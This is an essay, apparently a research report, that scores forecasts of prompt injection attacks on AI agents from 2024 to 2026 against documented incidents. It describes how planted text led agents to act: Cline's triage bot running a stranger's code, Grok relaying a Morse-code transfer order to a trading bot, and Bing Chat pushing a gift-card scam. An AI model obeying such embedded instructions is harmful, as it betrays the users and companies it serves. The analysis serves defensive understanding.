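This doesn't necessarily contradict Proofpoint. Sophos chose its examples to show the range of products on offer and didn't claim to list them all, and its account ends about three months before Proofpoint's. The injection tools may have appeared in between, or on forums that Sophos didn't cover. The comparison suggests that these tools were a small part of a much larger trade in AI products.

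Sophos also gives reasons to distrust all such advertisements. It had not validated the sellers' claims, and it observed that sellers mention AI as a marketing tactic. One seller promoted an update to Cobalt Strike, an established hacking tool, by advertising a new connection to Claude that mostly added convenience. Many forum members were also skeptical, and only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their toolkits. The same caution should apply to claims about a generator of injected PDFs.

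The security company ESET examined 900,000 agent skills, small add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, in public repositories. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, while the number that were merely suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000.

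Citing this as a fivefold rise in prompt injection would be wrong, because only some malicious skills contain text that overrides the user's instructions. Others download malware or steal data with ordinary code. Users also install the skills themselves, so a malicious skill is more like a malicious app than an email from a stranger. And the figures count listings, not installations. They do show that criminals have become interested in agents, and that some prefer methods that work without manipulating the model.

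### Three losses that don't count

A loss reaches level 4 only if the injection caused it, meaning that untrusted text gained the attacker something. A loss does not count if the attacker already had the access and only used an AI system once inside. Several well-known incidents of 2025 do not meet this standard.

In March 2025 a thief took about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000, from AIXBT, an automated cryptocurrency commentator with its own wallet. The thief had broken into the dashboard its operators used to control it, and so could give the agent orders directly, without hiding them in a web page for it to read.

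In July an attacker got a prompt into an official release of Amazon's Q extension, a coding assistant. It was a prompt with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said no customer's resources were affected. Here too, the attacker used the prompt only after gaining the ability to change the product's code, and could have added a conventional destructive program instead.

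The attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, did far more harm. In August attackers published tampered versions containing malware that searched developers' computers for passwords and keys, partly by prompting any AI coding assistants it found installed. Many victims lost secrets, but the malware was already running with their permissions before it prompted an assistant. The attackers first gained access by putting a specially written title on a proposed code change. An ordinary command interpreter executed the title, so no language model had to be fooled.

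These incidents are worrying for other reasons. For example, a coding assistant is useful to malware because it can already navigate the machine. But counting the incidents as prompt injection would credit forecasters with something they didn't predict, and better defenses against untrusted text would not have prevented any of the three.

### The Cline release

Six months after the Nx attack, another attack that began with a title passed the test. It targeted Cline, another AI coding assistant. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated helper, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site where they keep their code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the helper could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) later acknowledged that this effectively let every GitHub user run commands through the helper.

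In rough outline, a stranger would file a bug report with an instruction in its title. The helper would read the title, treat the instruction as part of its task and run the stranger's code. The helper has no permission to change Cline's own code, but it shares temporary storage with the job that builds the nightly releases. By tampering with that storage, the stranger could also run code in the release job, which holds the credentials for publishing new versions.

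Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered this and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. He got no answer, tried several more times, and published the flaw on February 9. Cline removed the helper within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. One was a token for npm, the registry from which developers install such packages, but Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working.

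On February 17 someone used that token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack on Cline to Khan's tests rather than to Khan's later article. In a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury recovered a deleted bug report from January 28, twelve days before the article. Its title contained an injection copied from the tests, which Khan had been running in a public repository. Bargury concluded that an unknown person, using an account named to resemble an official GitHub one, had spotted the tests and tried the attack on the real target.

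Cline says only that an attacker "could" use this route, and never states that the January injection yielded the token. The attacker also deleted files that would have helped to show it. But Cline gives no other explanation for how the token leaked. Cline removed the vulnerable helper on February 9, so whoever used this route must have taken the token by then. Bargury has high confidence in the account, and it is hard to think of a better one.

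LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a security company's blog, which reported about 4,000 downloads. That could mean fewer than 4,000 developer machines, because automated systems also download packages and one developer may download the same package several times. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft had seen a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads had an effect.

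Cline rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and no user data was stolen. Bargury thought the severity could hardly be higher because the attacker could publish anything to Cline's users under Cline's name. Both are right, since the attack could have done enormous harm but only put an unwanted program on some developers' computers.

The incident rates level 4 on the exploitation scale, which is based on actual harm, because a named company lost control of its release channel and people outside the company received software they had not agreed to.

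Bargury judged the evidence from the Cline attack more consistent with a research demonstration than with a malicious campaign. The payload was harmless, and the same account had also probed a test repository in which the software company New Relic invited bug hunters to look for flaws. Both facts suggest research. But installing software on strangers' computers goes well beyond a proof of concept, whatever the motive.

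The case supports forecasts that a company would be compromised through prompt injection much more strongly than forecasts that criminals would make money from it. It also involved two human failures that had little to do with language models, an ignored warning and a botched change of credentials. Avoiding either one would probably have prevented the February release.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft connected with an AI tool was on October 29, 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. If prompt injection had caused it, the theft would have largely settled the debate over whether the warnings were exaggerated.

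Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarized Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and held several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, ending with a coding test that contained malware.

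On October 20, the attackers took control of the systems of two wallet developers, working from the engineer's compromised computer with the help of one of Binance's internal AI tools. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

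The attackers got in with malware and had been on an employee's machine for weeks before they used the AI tool. The published account describes no prompt injection. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, called the use of the victim's own AI tool new but said every other step was conventional and didn't require a model.

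Some headlines gave AI a larger role. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed the theft on employees who were "vibe coding", or letting AI write their programs. But according to the same article, the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. People fell for similar tricks long before AI could write code.

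The public summaries don't explain what the attackers did with the internal tool. They may simply have given it commands from the engineer's account, using it like any other stolen tool. They may also have planted text where a colleague's AI system would read it, which would be indirect injection even if malware gave the attackers their initial access. The difference matters for scoring because the second version would make Binance a case of injection helping to cause a loss of billions.

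Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, reported on November 24 that the exchange had hired three security firms to review its procedures. Their reviews may provide more evidence, but as of early December none of the firms appears to have published findings. The theft doesn't count as a prompt injection attack until someone describes an injection.

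### What breach statistics would miss

Verizon, IBM and CrowdStrike publish widely cited annual reports on breaches and attackers, but the way these reports classify incidents makes it hard to count prompt injection attacks. Verizon's has long sorted incidents by what the attacker did, under headings such as hacking, malware and social engineering. IBM's lists how attackers first got in, such as through phishing or stolen credentials. CrowdStrike's covers the groups the company tracks and the methods they use.

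Reports that use categories like these can easily miss prompt injection. The Cline incident would fit under stolen credentials or attacks on the software supply chain. A successful version of Barracuda's email would be counted as phishing. The $3 license key would probably not be recorded at all, because nobody hires investigators over such a small amount. A report could therefore have no heading for prompt injection even in a year when several such attacks had succeeded.

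Investigators have no category for cases where an AI system sent out money or files by itself and nobody had stolen a password or installed malware. This is better evidence against mass exploitation, because if criminals were routinely robbing companies this way, investigators would keep finding such cases and would need a name for them fairly soon. The low number of recorded incidents in OWASP's ranking also suggests that exploitation is not widespread.

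A correctly named category could also mislead. Investigators might file the Nx attack under malicious prompts because the malware used them, even though the prompts gave the attackers no new access. A broader heading such as "AI-related incidents" would be worse, because it would include the Binance theft, whose $6.3 billion would far exceed every other loss in the table.

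## Security companies' predictions, scored

Every winter, security companies publish predictions for the coming year, partly as research and partly as advertising. The table below scores 13 of these annual predictions, plus two that companies made in 2026 after studying real injections. All of them are about prompt injection, or attacks on AI agents more generally, in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The sample isn't exhaustive. It has only two forecasts for 2025, and it leaves out companies that never mentioned the subject, even though not predicting attacks was fairly accurate for 2024.

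### The forecasters and what they sell

Five forecasts are for 2024. One is from WatchGuard, which sells firewalls and other network protection. Andy Patel, then a researcher at WithSecure, which sells security software and consulting, made another in Global Security Mag's *2024 Predictions Commentary* (2023). Golan (2023) wrote *5 Predictions on AI & Security for 2024* for Prompt Security, a start-up that protects companies' use of generative AI. JP Perez-Etchegoyen of Onapsis, which protects business software, contributed a forecast to BigDATAwire's *Buckle Up* (2024). The fifth is in *Dragon's Byte* (2025) from Harmonic Security, which sells controls on what employees share with AI tools. The page is dated 2025 but treats 2024 as the year ahead.

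The two predictions for 2025 are in *AI, Data Security and CISO Shifts*, from Proofpoint, which is mainly an email security company, and *The Artificial Future*, from Trend Micro, which sells most kinds of security software. Proofpoint's predictions were public by 17 December 2024, when the Brazilian site IT Section covered them in *Proofpoint aponta as principais tendências de IA em cibersegurança para 2025* (2024).

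*Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) summarizes the 2026 outlook of Google Cloud, which sells computing and security services. *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* is by Palo Alto Networks, a company best known for firewalls. CrowdStrike, whose forecast appeared in IT Brief New Zealand, built its business on endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack. *The Year Ahead* (2025) is by Darktrace, whose software monitors networks for unusual behavior. BetaNews' *Cyber experts warn AI will accelerate attacks and overwhelm defenders in 2026* includes a forecast by Jason Soroko of Sectigo, which sells the digital certificates that prove a website's identity. The last yearly forecast is in Proofpoint's *Cybersecurity in 2026*.

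| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| WatchGuard, late 2023 | In 2024 a "criminal attacker or researcher" will "manipulate an LLM into leaking private data" | Came true | A researcher's demonstration is enough |
| WithSecure, in Global Security Mag, November 2023 | AI personal assistants "may be the motivating factor" for real attacks such as prompt injection | Cannot be scored | "May", and no firm date |
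| Golan, Prompt Security, 27 December 2023 | "Some game-changing incidents" in 2024 and, "soon", a malicious injection "leading to painful consequences" | Did not come true by its date | Needs level 4, and 2024 ended at level 2 |
| Harmonic Security, late 2023 | "More than one" AI app will "get hit next year" | Did not come true by its date | Needs at least two cases at level 4 |
| Onapsis, in BigDATAwire, 9 January 2024 | Demand for protection against threats like prompt injection "will reach unprecedented levels" | Cannot be scored | Predicts a market, not attacks |
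| Proofpoint, December 2024 | 2025 will bring "initial attempts by threat actors to manipulate private data sources" that AI reads | Came true | Evidence reached level 3 in December 2025 (a generous reading) |
| Trend Micro, 16 December 2024 | In 2025 AI agents "will become more attractive targets for malware authors" | Cannot be scored | Attractiveness has no threshold |
| Google Cloud, in Greenberg, 4 November 2025 | 2026 will bring "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems" | Cannot be scored | No starting count |
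| Palo Alto Networks, November 2025 | In 2026 "adversaries will no longer make humans their primary target" | Still open, nearly due | Needs level 5, and criminals still mostly target people |
| CrowdStrike, in IT Brief New Zealand, late 2025 | In 2026 AI Detection and Response "will become as essential as EDR" | Cannot be scored | Predicts a market, not attacks |
| Darktrace, 22 December 2025 | 2026 will bring "the first major story of an indirect prompt injection attack against companies" | Came true | The Cline release in February 2026 |
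| Sectigo, in BetaNews, late 2025 | 2026 will bring "the first publicly acknowledged Fortune 500 material breach caused by prompt injection" | Still open, nearly due | No such breach is publicly known |
| Proofpoint, late 2025 | In 2026 "prompt paths" will replace "the old model of phishing" | Still open, nearly due | Needs level 5, and phishing thrives |
| Google, April 2026 | The "scale and sophistication" of attempts will "grow in the near future" | Cannot be scored | No date, though sophistication has grown |
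| Proofpoint, July 2026 | Injections in calendar invitations and advertisements are "likely" in "upcoming months" | Still open | Neither is known from a real attack |

None of the 15 forecasts came with a probability, so none can have a Brier score.

### An easy forecast for 2024

WatchGuard's forecast was the only one for 2024 that came true, but it was almost certain to, because it covered researchers as well as criminals and researchers had already done what it predicted. Harmonic Security mentioned in its own list that a team at Google DeepMind had recently got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. Demonstrations continued in 2024. In August, for example, the security company PromptArmor showed how an injection could make Slack's AI assistant leak a secret from a private channel. Without the words "or researcher", the forecast would have required a criminal to steal private data,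 which is level 4.

WatchGuard used the same formula for virtual-reality headsets, predicting that "either a researcher or malicious hacker" would find a way to reconstruct the user's surroundings from the sensors. In another heading it predicted a boom in sales of AI tools for targeted phishing, but the text below required only that "at least one" such tool appear for sale. This isn't dishonest, since anyone can read the conditions, but a reader who remembers only the headings will credit the company with foreseeing widespread crime.

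### Attackers who didn't turn up in 2024

Golan and Harmonic Security made riskier predictions, because both expected attackers to do real harm. Golan thought that by the end of 2024 more than half of software companies, and more than a quarter of all organizations, would have their own generative AI application in use. He suspected that as these went live, an injection would let an attacker run code, gain extra permissions or read a very large company's critical data.

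Harmonic Security expected attackers to start with small apps built on early GPT models with weak security. The likeliest victims would be apps that held sensitive data and had permission to act by themselves, which attackers would find too tempting to pass up. (If "get hit" includes ordinary hacking, the forecast is much easier to satisfy. But it follows directly from a passage about prompt injection, so that is the fair reading.)

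By the end of 2024 there was no public evidence of such an attack. The nearest later match is the hijacked Cline release of February 2026, which involved an AI assistant that could run commands and that any stranger could write to. Harmonic had described that sort of target quite well. But the incident didn't fulfill either forecast, even late, because Harmonic's required more than one victim and Golan's required painful consequences, and the Cline attacker did little damage.

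Golan's forecast can be scored, although his hedging leaves room for disagreement. He asked readers to apply "a dose of cynicism" and wrote "I suspect", but "I suspect we will" still expresses a belief that something is more likely than not, unlike Patel's "may", which is compatible with any outcome.

Patel's forecast can't be scored because it gave no date, but it is more useful to read today than either of the failed ones. He expected assistants to search the web, send email and edit calendars for their owners. He also expected attackers to combine tricks against these assistants with search engine optimization, which pushes a page up the search results. In July 2026 Zscaler described two campaigns that did this, including the one with the $3 license key. Patel had named a cause and a method, and anyone who had used his forecast to decide what to defend would have done well.

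Other forecasts for 2024 raised prompt injection, then switched to a different threat. In Global Security Mag's *2024 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2023), Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens observed that people could already fall prey to prompt injection, then predicted that criminals would use AI to attack industrial control systems. Steve Malone of Egress, an email security company, made a similar switch in BigDATAwire. He expected attackers to take over AI assistants and cause breaches. He supported this with a survey in which 72% of security leaders worried about chatbots improving phishing emails, which has no bearing on whether attackers will hijack assistants.

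### First attempts in 2025

Proofpoint's forecast for 2025 is the best in the sample. Daniel Rapp, the company's chief AI and data officer, expected only "initial attempts" by criminals to trick AI systems through emails and documents the systems read. He specified a year and a type of attacker, and set a threshold low enough to be realistic. The forecast could still have failed, since Kaspersky found no malicious injections when it searched its collection of scam emails in 2024.

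The verdict is generous, though. The evidence that reached level 3 in December 2025 was a scam page addressed to AI ad reviewers, and a public web page isn't what Proofpoint meant by private data. The criminal emails described in the previous section became public only in 2026, so a stricter scorer would mark this prediction "Came true late".

Trend Micro predicted that agents would become more attractive targets, which nobody can check, and mentioned prompt injection only in its advice on defense. Its most accurate remark was that a company's internal chatbots could help criminals understand the company's defenses after a break-in. In August 2025 the malware in the Nx attack prompted the AI assistants it found on developers' computers, and in October 2026 the Binance thieves used one of the exchange's internal AI tools. Neither case counts as prompt injection, but a company that had acted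 on the remark would have been better prepared for both.

Palo Alto Networks' *The Convergence of Cybersecurity and AI*, also for 2025, predicted that attackers would increasingly target the machine-learning models that detect threats. That is an older concern about keeping a detector from recognizing threats, and it differs from prompt injection, in which attackers give instructions to an AI assistant.

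CrowdStrike (2026) reported that attackers had put malicious prompts into generative AI tools at over 90 organizations to make the tools write commands for stealing credentials. That description alone can't support level 4 for 2025, because it also fits the Nx attack, in which malware already running on a victim's computer supplied the prompts. If strangers' text had fooled the tools at 90 unrelated organizations, 2025 would have ended at level 4 or higher, and Rapp's forecast would look too cautious.

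Few security companies check their old predictions. HarfangLab, a French company, does, and concluded that most of its predictions for 2025 "appeared relevant", though it acknowledged that the extent was hard to determine. A relevant prediction can still be false, and predictions are much easier to check when they include a threshold.

### Forecasts due on 31 December 2026

The yearly forecasts for 2026 have less than four weeks to run. Soroko's is the easiest to check, because the Fortune 500 is a published ranking of the largest US companies by revenue, and US-listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident to the financial regulator within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. No company in the ranking is publicly known to have reported a material breach caused by prompt injection. Neither Cline, a start-up, nor Binance is in the ranking.

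Even this forecast could be hard to score. An official filing can describe what the attackers took without naming the technique, so the cause of a December breach might not be acknowledged until well into 2027. As quoted by BetaNews, Soroko's forecast requires public acknowledgment in 2026, so an explanation in 2027 would miss the deadline.

Palo Alto Networks made the boldest claim in the sample, that attackers would stop making humans their primary target and go after agents instead. That would require attacks on agents to be routine, and nothing in the public record comes close. In July Proofpoint wrote that criminals had shifted toward attacking AI systems less than many security leaders might have expected, because targeting people was "still highly effective". The known criminal injections support this. The scam page that Palo Alto's own researchers found in December 2025 was meant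 to get a fraudulent ad past an AI reviewer so that human shoppers would see it. The phishing email Barracuda reported was meant to make an assistant recommend an attachment to its human owner.

In the same forecast, adversaries *will* go after agents, but a hijacked agent *can* execute trades, delete backups or copy the whole customer database. If the year brings many feeble attempts and no such disaster, the company can still claim it was right. It had also declared 2026 "The Year of the Defender", in which defenders would decisively pull ahead. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Predictions for Autonomous AI* (2025), which announced the list, the company's security intelligence chief, Wendi Whitmore, said that "the ultimate opportunity is for defenders". Attacks could surge in the same year that defenders pull ahead, but predicting both leaves very few outcomes that would count against the forecast.

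Darktrace predicted a "major story", not a level of crime, and the Cline release fits that prediction. An outsider used text to trick an AI agent, and a company lost control of its software as a result. Several technology publications covered it, though readers may disagree about whether that makes it a "major story". Darktrace's heading made a stronger claim than its text, predicting a "front-page breach". Judged by the heading, the forecast is "Still open", because the Cline release was news mostly to developers and security people.

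Google Cloud's forecast of "a significant rise" in targeted attacks on company AI systems in 2026 is probably right about the direction, but nobody can confirm it. Greenberg wrote that the company's forecasts contained no "crystal ball" predictions and rested on trends it was already observing, but the company didn't publish the trend behind this one. Without a count of attacks in 2025, "a significant rise" could mean an increase from two to five or from 2,000 to 5,000. More attempts became public in 2026 than in 2025, but more people were also looking for them.

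Several other statements for 2026 resemble forecasts but can't be scored. Trend Micro predicted in *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats* that "new risks" would emerge, including prompt injection, but the attack had been named more than three years earlier. In Cyber Daily, Brad Jones, head of security at the data company Snowflake, called prompt injection "one of the biggest risks" with AI agents, which could be true even in a year with no attacks. In *Looking ahead*, Shah (2026) quoted Josh Taylor of the security company Fortra on what companies will realize "the first time an AI agent gets compromised through prompt injection". Taylor assumed such an attack would happen but gave no date.

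Some of Trend Micro's predictions were more careful. For malicious AI models uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, it said that cases had already occurred and that it foresaw "minor incidents of this sort in 2026", which is specific enough to check. A few pages earlier, it had said that it had seen no cases of criminals registering software packages under names that AI coding tools make up, but that such attacks were "only a matter of time". Proofpoint reported in July that many researchers used the same words about criminal prompt injection. A forecast like this has no deadline, so it could be confirmed at any time but never proved wrong.

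The yearly lists did better at predicting attacks carried out by AI. When it announced its outlook, Trend Micro (2025) said that AI agents would find and exploit weaknesses for criminals without human input. By November 2026, Darktrace was finding traces of ARTEX, an open-source system whose AI agents scan and break into networks with little human help, in its customers' networks. Some reported intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. Lists of predictions often group attacks *by* AI with attacks *on* AI, which makes it easy to mistake accurate predictions about the first for accurate predictions about the second.

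### Forecasts from observed attacks

The two remaining forecasts came from teams that had just studied real injections. Google had scanned the public web and found mostly crude attempts, but it expected this to change for two reasons. AI systems were becoming more capable, and so more valuable to hijack. Earlier systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after an injection had worked. Attackers had also begun to automate their work with agents, which lowers the cost of an attack.

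Attempts seem to have become more sophisticated since April. Zscaler's traps, with their small payments and high search rankings, and Barracuda's email were better designed than the pages in Google's scan. The scale is unknown because no comparable scan has appeared since. The forecast gave no date beyond "the near future", so it gets no score, even though it has held up so far.

Proofpoint based its forecast on tools it had found for sale on criminal forums. It expected injections to appear in calendar invitations and in advertisements that load into otherwise normal web pages. One seller's sample advertisement hid an instruction in an image's text description, which people don't normally see. The instruction told an agent to steal passwords from files on the user's computer. Five months later, the public record of real attacks includes neither variant, though the samples show that somebody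 has built both. Proofpoint gave its timeframe as "upcoming months", so this forecast will soon need a verdict as well.

Proofpoint has published both a yearly list of predictions and findings from researchers who watch attackers, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The researchers were much closer to the truth. In the company's list for 2026, Ravi Ithal, its product and technology chief for AI security, wrote that "prompt paths", or ways of tricking an agent into exposing data, would replace the old model of phishing. About seven months into the forecast period, Proofpoint's threat researchers, who follow criminals' forums and campaigns, found that phishing people still worked so well that criminals had little reason to change.

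But they also had an easier job, because they were writing in the middle of 2026 about the next few months, when the first criminal attempts were already public. Neither they nor Google's team gave a firm date, so neither forecast has been scored "Came true". And the best forecast for 2025 came from Rapp, an executive contributing to a yearly list, who made a modest claim, as the threat researchers did.

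Another forecast on the same Global Security Mag page as Patel's offers a stronger argument for watching attackers. Stephen Robinson, a threat intelligence analyst at WithSecure, predicted mass exploitation of file-transfer servers. A ransomware gang called Cl0p had recently stolen files from many organizations through a flaw in one such product, MOVEit, and Robinson expected more attacks like it. In December 2024 Cl0p did it again with file-transfer software from a company called Cleo. Robinson had extrapolated from a crime that had already made money, while nobody forecasting prompt injection in 2023 had such a crime to extrapolate from.

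### Where the selling shows

Three security companies saw roughly the same threat, and each recommended a remedy much like the product it already sold. Palo Alto Networks, the firewall company, predicted that customers would adopt an "AI firewall" as part of the only kind of tool able to stop attacks at machine speed. CrowdStrike, which made its name in endpoint detection and response, told readers of IT Brief New Zealand that AI detection and response would become as essential as endpoint detection, and it sells a product of that name. Darktrace, whose software looks for unusual behavior, advised companies to evaluate their agents by behavior.

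Some of the forecasts are only about demand for security products. Perez-Etchegoyen's "unprecedented levels" were nearly certain in a market that barely existed the year before, since any growth would set a record. Golan, whose start-up sold AI security and stood to benefit, expected most companies to budget for it in 2024. Such forecasts can come true without any attacks, because worry alone can lead customers to buy protection.

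The link between a company's products and its claims about attacks is weaker. Soroko predicted the most alarming specific event in the sample, a material breach at one of America's largest companies. His company sells digital certificates, which do little to stop prompt injection. WatchGuard's prediction that service providers would turn to unified security platforms suited its business, but the company kept it separate from its prediction about language models. The sample has too few companies to establish a pattern in either direction.

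CrowdStrike used a sales slogan in a forecast and later presented it as a finding. Its technology chief, Elia Zaitsev, said in the forecast that attackers were turning "prompts into the new malware". In 2026 the company used nearly the same phrase as a heading in the announcement of its threat report, above the figure of 90 organizations. As explained earlier, that figure may refer to ordinary malware that wrote prompts.

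Proofpoint's threat researchers wrote in July that they had not seen hidden-text injection used regularly or on a large scale. But in a 2026 sales brief, the company told customers it had observed "thousands of emails targeting AI agents" that year. Both statements can be accurate, because Proofpoint also said in the brief that its systems process 2.1 trillion emails a year. Even 10,000 emails aimed at agents would be about one in 210 million.

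## Independent researchers' warnings, scored

Security companies profit when customers fear an attack, which is a reason to discount their forecasts. Several independent researchers, who have less to gain from fear, expected the same attacks. The most persistent is Simon Willison, who by his own account has predicted every six months since about 2023 that a headline-making attack was coming, and has been wrong each time.

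### What researchers showed in 2023, and what they predicted

The February 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues contains many demonstrations and very few predictions. One target was a chat application they had built, with tools for searching the web, handling email and saving notes. Every tool returned material the team had prepared, and the application could not contact any real system. An email containing an injection made the assistant there look up the user's contacts and forward the injection to them. Another injection made the assistant save a copy of the injection in its notes, and the copy took effect in a later session.

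To avoid affecting real Bing Chat users, the team hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computers, then opened the pages in Microsoft's browser, where a sidebar let the chatbot read them. The chatbot told the user about a free Amazon gift card and gave a link for claiming it. In another test, it made small talk with a researcher posing as a journalist, learned a name, and pressed the researcher to follow a link. The team also tried injections on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code. The injections worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs.

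The team measured no success rates, and because a researcher played the victim, the tests can't show how many people would have fallen for the gift card. They did show that the attack took little skill. The prompts often worked on the first try, and the team left the spelling mistakes in to make that point.

Greshake and colleagues were cautious about whether criminals would adopt their attacks, writing only that these "might cause immediate harm to users". A firm prediction of immediate harm would have been nearly three years early, since the first loss with good evidence of an injection behind it was the hijacked Cline release of February 2026.

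Their list of possible methods has proved much more accurate. They described attackers pushing malicious pages up the search results, which Zscaler found in July 2026, and emailing instructions to people's assistants, which Barracuda found by October. They named automated screening, such as spam detection, as a target, and the scam page of December 2025 targeted an AI ad reviewer. They also foresaw undisclosed advertising in chatbots' answers, which is roughly what companies want from their "Summarize with AI" buttons.

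The researchers also wrote an injection in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and Bing Chat decoded and obeyed it. Three years later, on May 4, 2026, a thief used Morse code in a similar way, according to Zealynx's *Indirect prompt injection: the Web3 agent attack chain*. The thief replied in Morse code to a thread on X by the chatbot Grok. Grok translated the message into English, producing an order to Bankrbot, an automated trading bot that watches X for commands. Within seconds, Bankrbot sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, to the thief's wallet. The transfer is on a public ledger, so there is no doubt that it happened. This is a second case at level 4 of the exploitation scale, and a much clearer case of theft than the Cline hijack.

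One method on the list, the worm, has no known criminal use. A worm is an attack that spreads by copying itself, like the forwarded email in the mock-up. In July 2026, Willison described a version for Microsoft Word by the researcher Håkon Måløy, in which the Copilot assistant copies hidden instructions from a source document into the one it is helping to write. Måløy reported the flaw responsibly, but after 144 days' notice Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

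### Willison's forecast and how it changed

Willison gave prompt injection its name in 2022. In a conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk, he complained that companies confuse security with moderation. Moderation keeps a model from saying something offensive, but an attacker can still make the model leak private data or misuse its tools.

In June 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent. The agent can read private data, takes in text that strangers control, and has some way to send information out. An assistant that reads and answers email meets all three. Researchers have demonstrated such thefts many times, including with Superhuman's email assistant. Willison's forecasts are about when a criminal will commit one.

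Willison made the first of these predictions with a known deadline that summer, on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud. He said he was "very confident" that these problems would cause a "headline grabbing security breach" within six months. His August 13 post, *screaming in the cloud*, says he recorded the interview a few weeks earlier, so the six months ended between late January and February 13, 2026. The hijacked version of Cline came out on February 17. The injection that apparently made it possible dates from January 28, so the attacker may have been at work before the deadline, but the breach was not yet public and could not have made headlines in time.

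In January, Willison (2026) predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that there would be "a 'Challenger disaster' for coding agent security" within a year. He wrote that many people, himself included, let coding agents run with almost complete control of their computers, and each time nothing goes wrong, they conclude that it's fine. The worst case he could imagine was a worm that infects programmers' machines and adds itself to the packages they publish. He admitted that he makes a prediction like this every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen".

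This forecast allowed twice as much time as the summer's. It also covered only coding agents and raised the threshold from a breach to a disaster.

The same list included a much safer forecast, that the kākāpō, a rare flightless parrot in New Zealand, would have an outstanding breeding season. The birds breed only when rimu trees fruit heavily, and the trees were already in fruit. By April there were dozens of chicks, as Willison (2026) noted in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*. He knew what triggered breeding and could see that it had occurred, but for the disaster he could see only dangerous conditions that had existed for years.

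The event Willison predicted changed again in April, when he told Lenny Rachitsky of Lenny's Newsletter that there had been no headline-grabbing prompt injection in which "an attacker has stolen a million dollars". He still expected a disaster, but only "at some point", and said he had made some version of the prediction every six months for three years. In May he called Gemini Spark, Google's general personal assistant, a possible "top candidate" for the disaster, so he was no longer thinking only of coding agents. In August he returned to the January wording and the year 2026, and wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong.

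The January and April descriptions refer to quite different events. A $2 million theft through an email assistant, for example, would satisfy only the April one. A forecaster who wanted to claim success could pick whichever description matched the news. Willison has instead said repeatedly that the disaster he predicted hasn't happened.

### The Challenger argument

Willison's comparison with the space shuttle comes from *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published on his blog, Embrace The Red, in December 2025. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people in an organization come to accept a departure from the rules as normal.

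As Willison tells it, many people knew that the space shuttle's rubber O-ring seals were unreliable, but each safe return made NASA more confident, and the launches continued. In 1986 a seal failed, and Challenger was lost with its crew.

Rehberger thinks companies are doing the same with language models. A model doesn't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker supplies some of the text. A company lets it take an important action anyway, and usually nothing goes wrong. Because "it worked last time", the company gives the model more freedom or drops the human check. Each step is small, so nobody ever decides to accept a large risk. The company ends up treating the lack of a successful attack as proof that its security is good.

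In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post about the essay, Willison (2025) worried about whether anyone would care about prompt injection while there were no headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm.

If the argument is right, exposure should grow, and there is some evidence that it has. The first line of code for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email and other accounts, dates from November 25, 2025. By April, according to Willison, hundreds of thousands of people had set it up. Rachitsky, who had by then hosted two long conversations about why this was dangerous, told Willison that he had given his own OpenClaw read-only access to his work email, and acknowledged that doing so was dangerous in theory.

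The evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is more mixed. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether an action is safe instead of asking the user, and in August it became the default on most plans. Asking the user had offered little protection. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. The testers' behavior fits what Rehberger describes, since people who have clicked "OK" all day without an accident will probably click it again. But replacing their approval with a better filter is the opposite of what he fears. OpenAI also added a protection in June, an optional Lockdown Mode that restricts what ChatGPT can send out.

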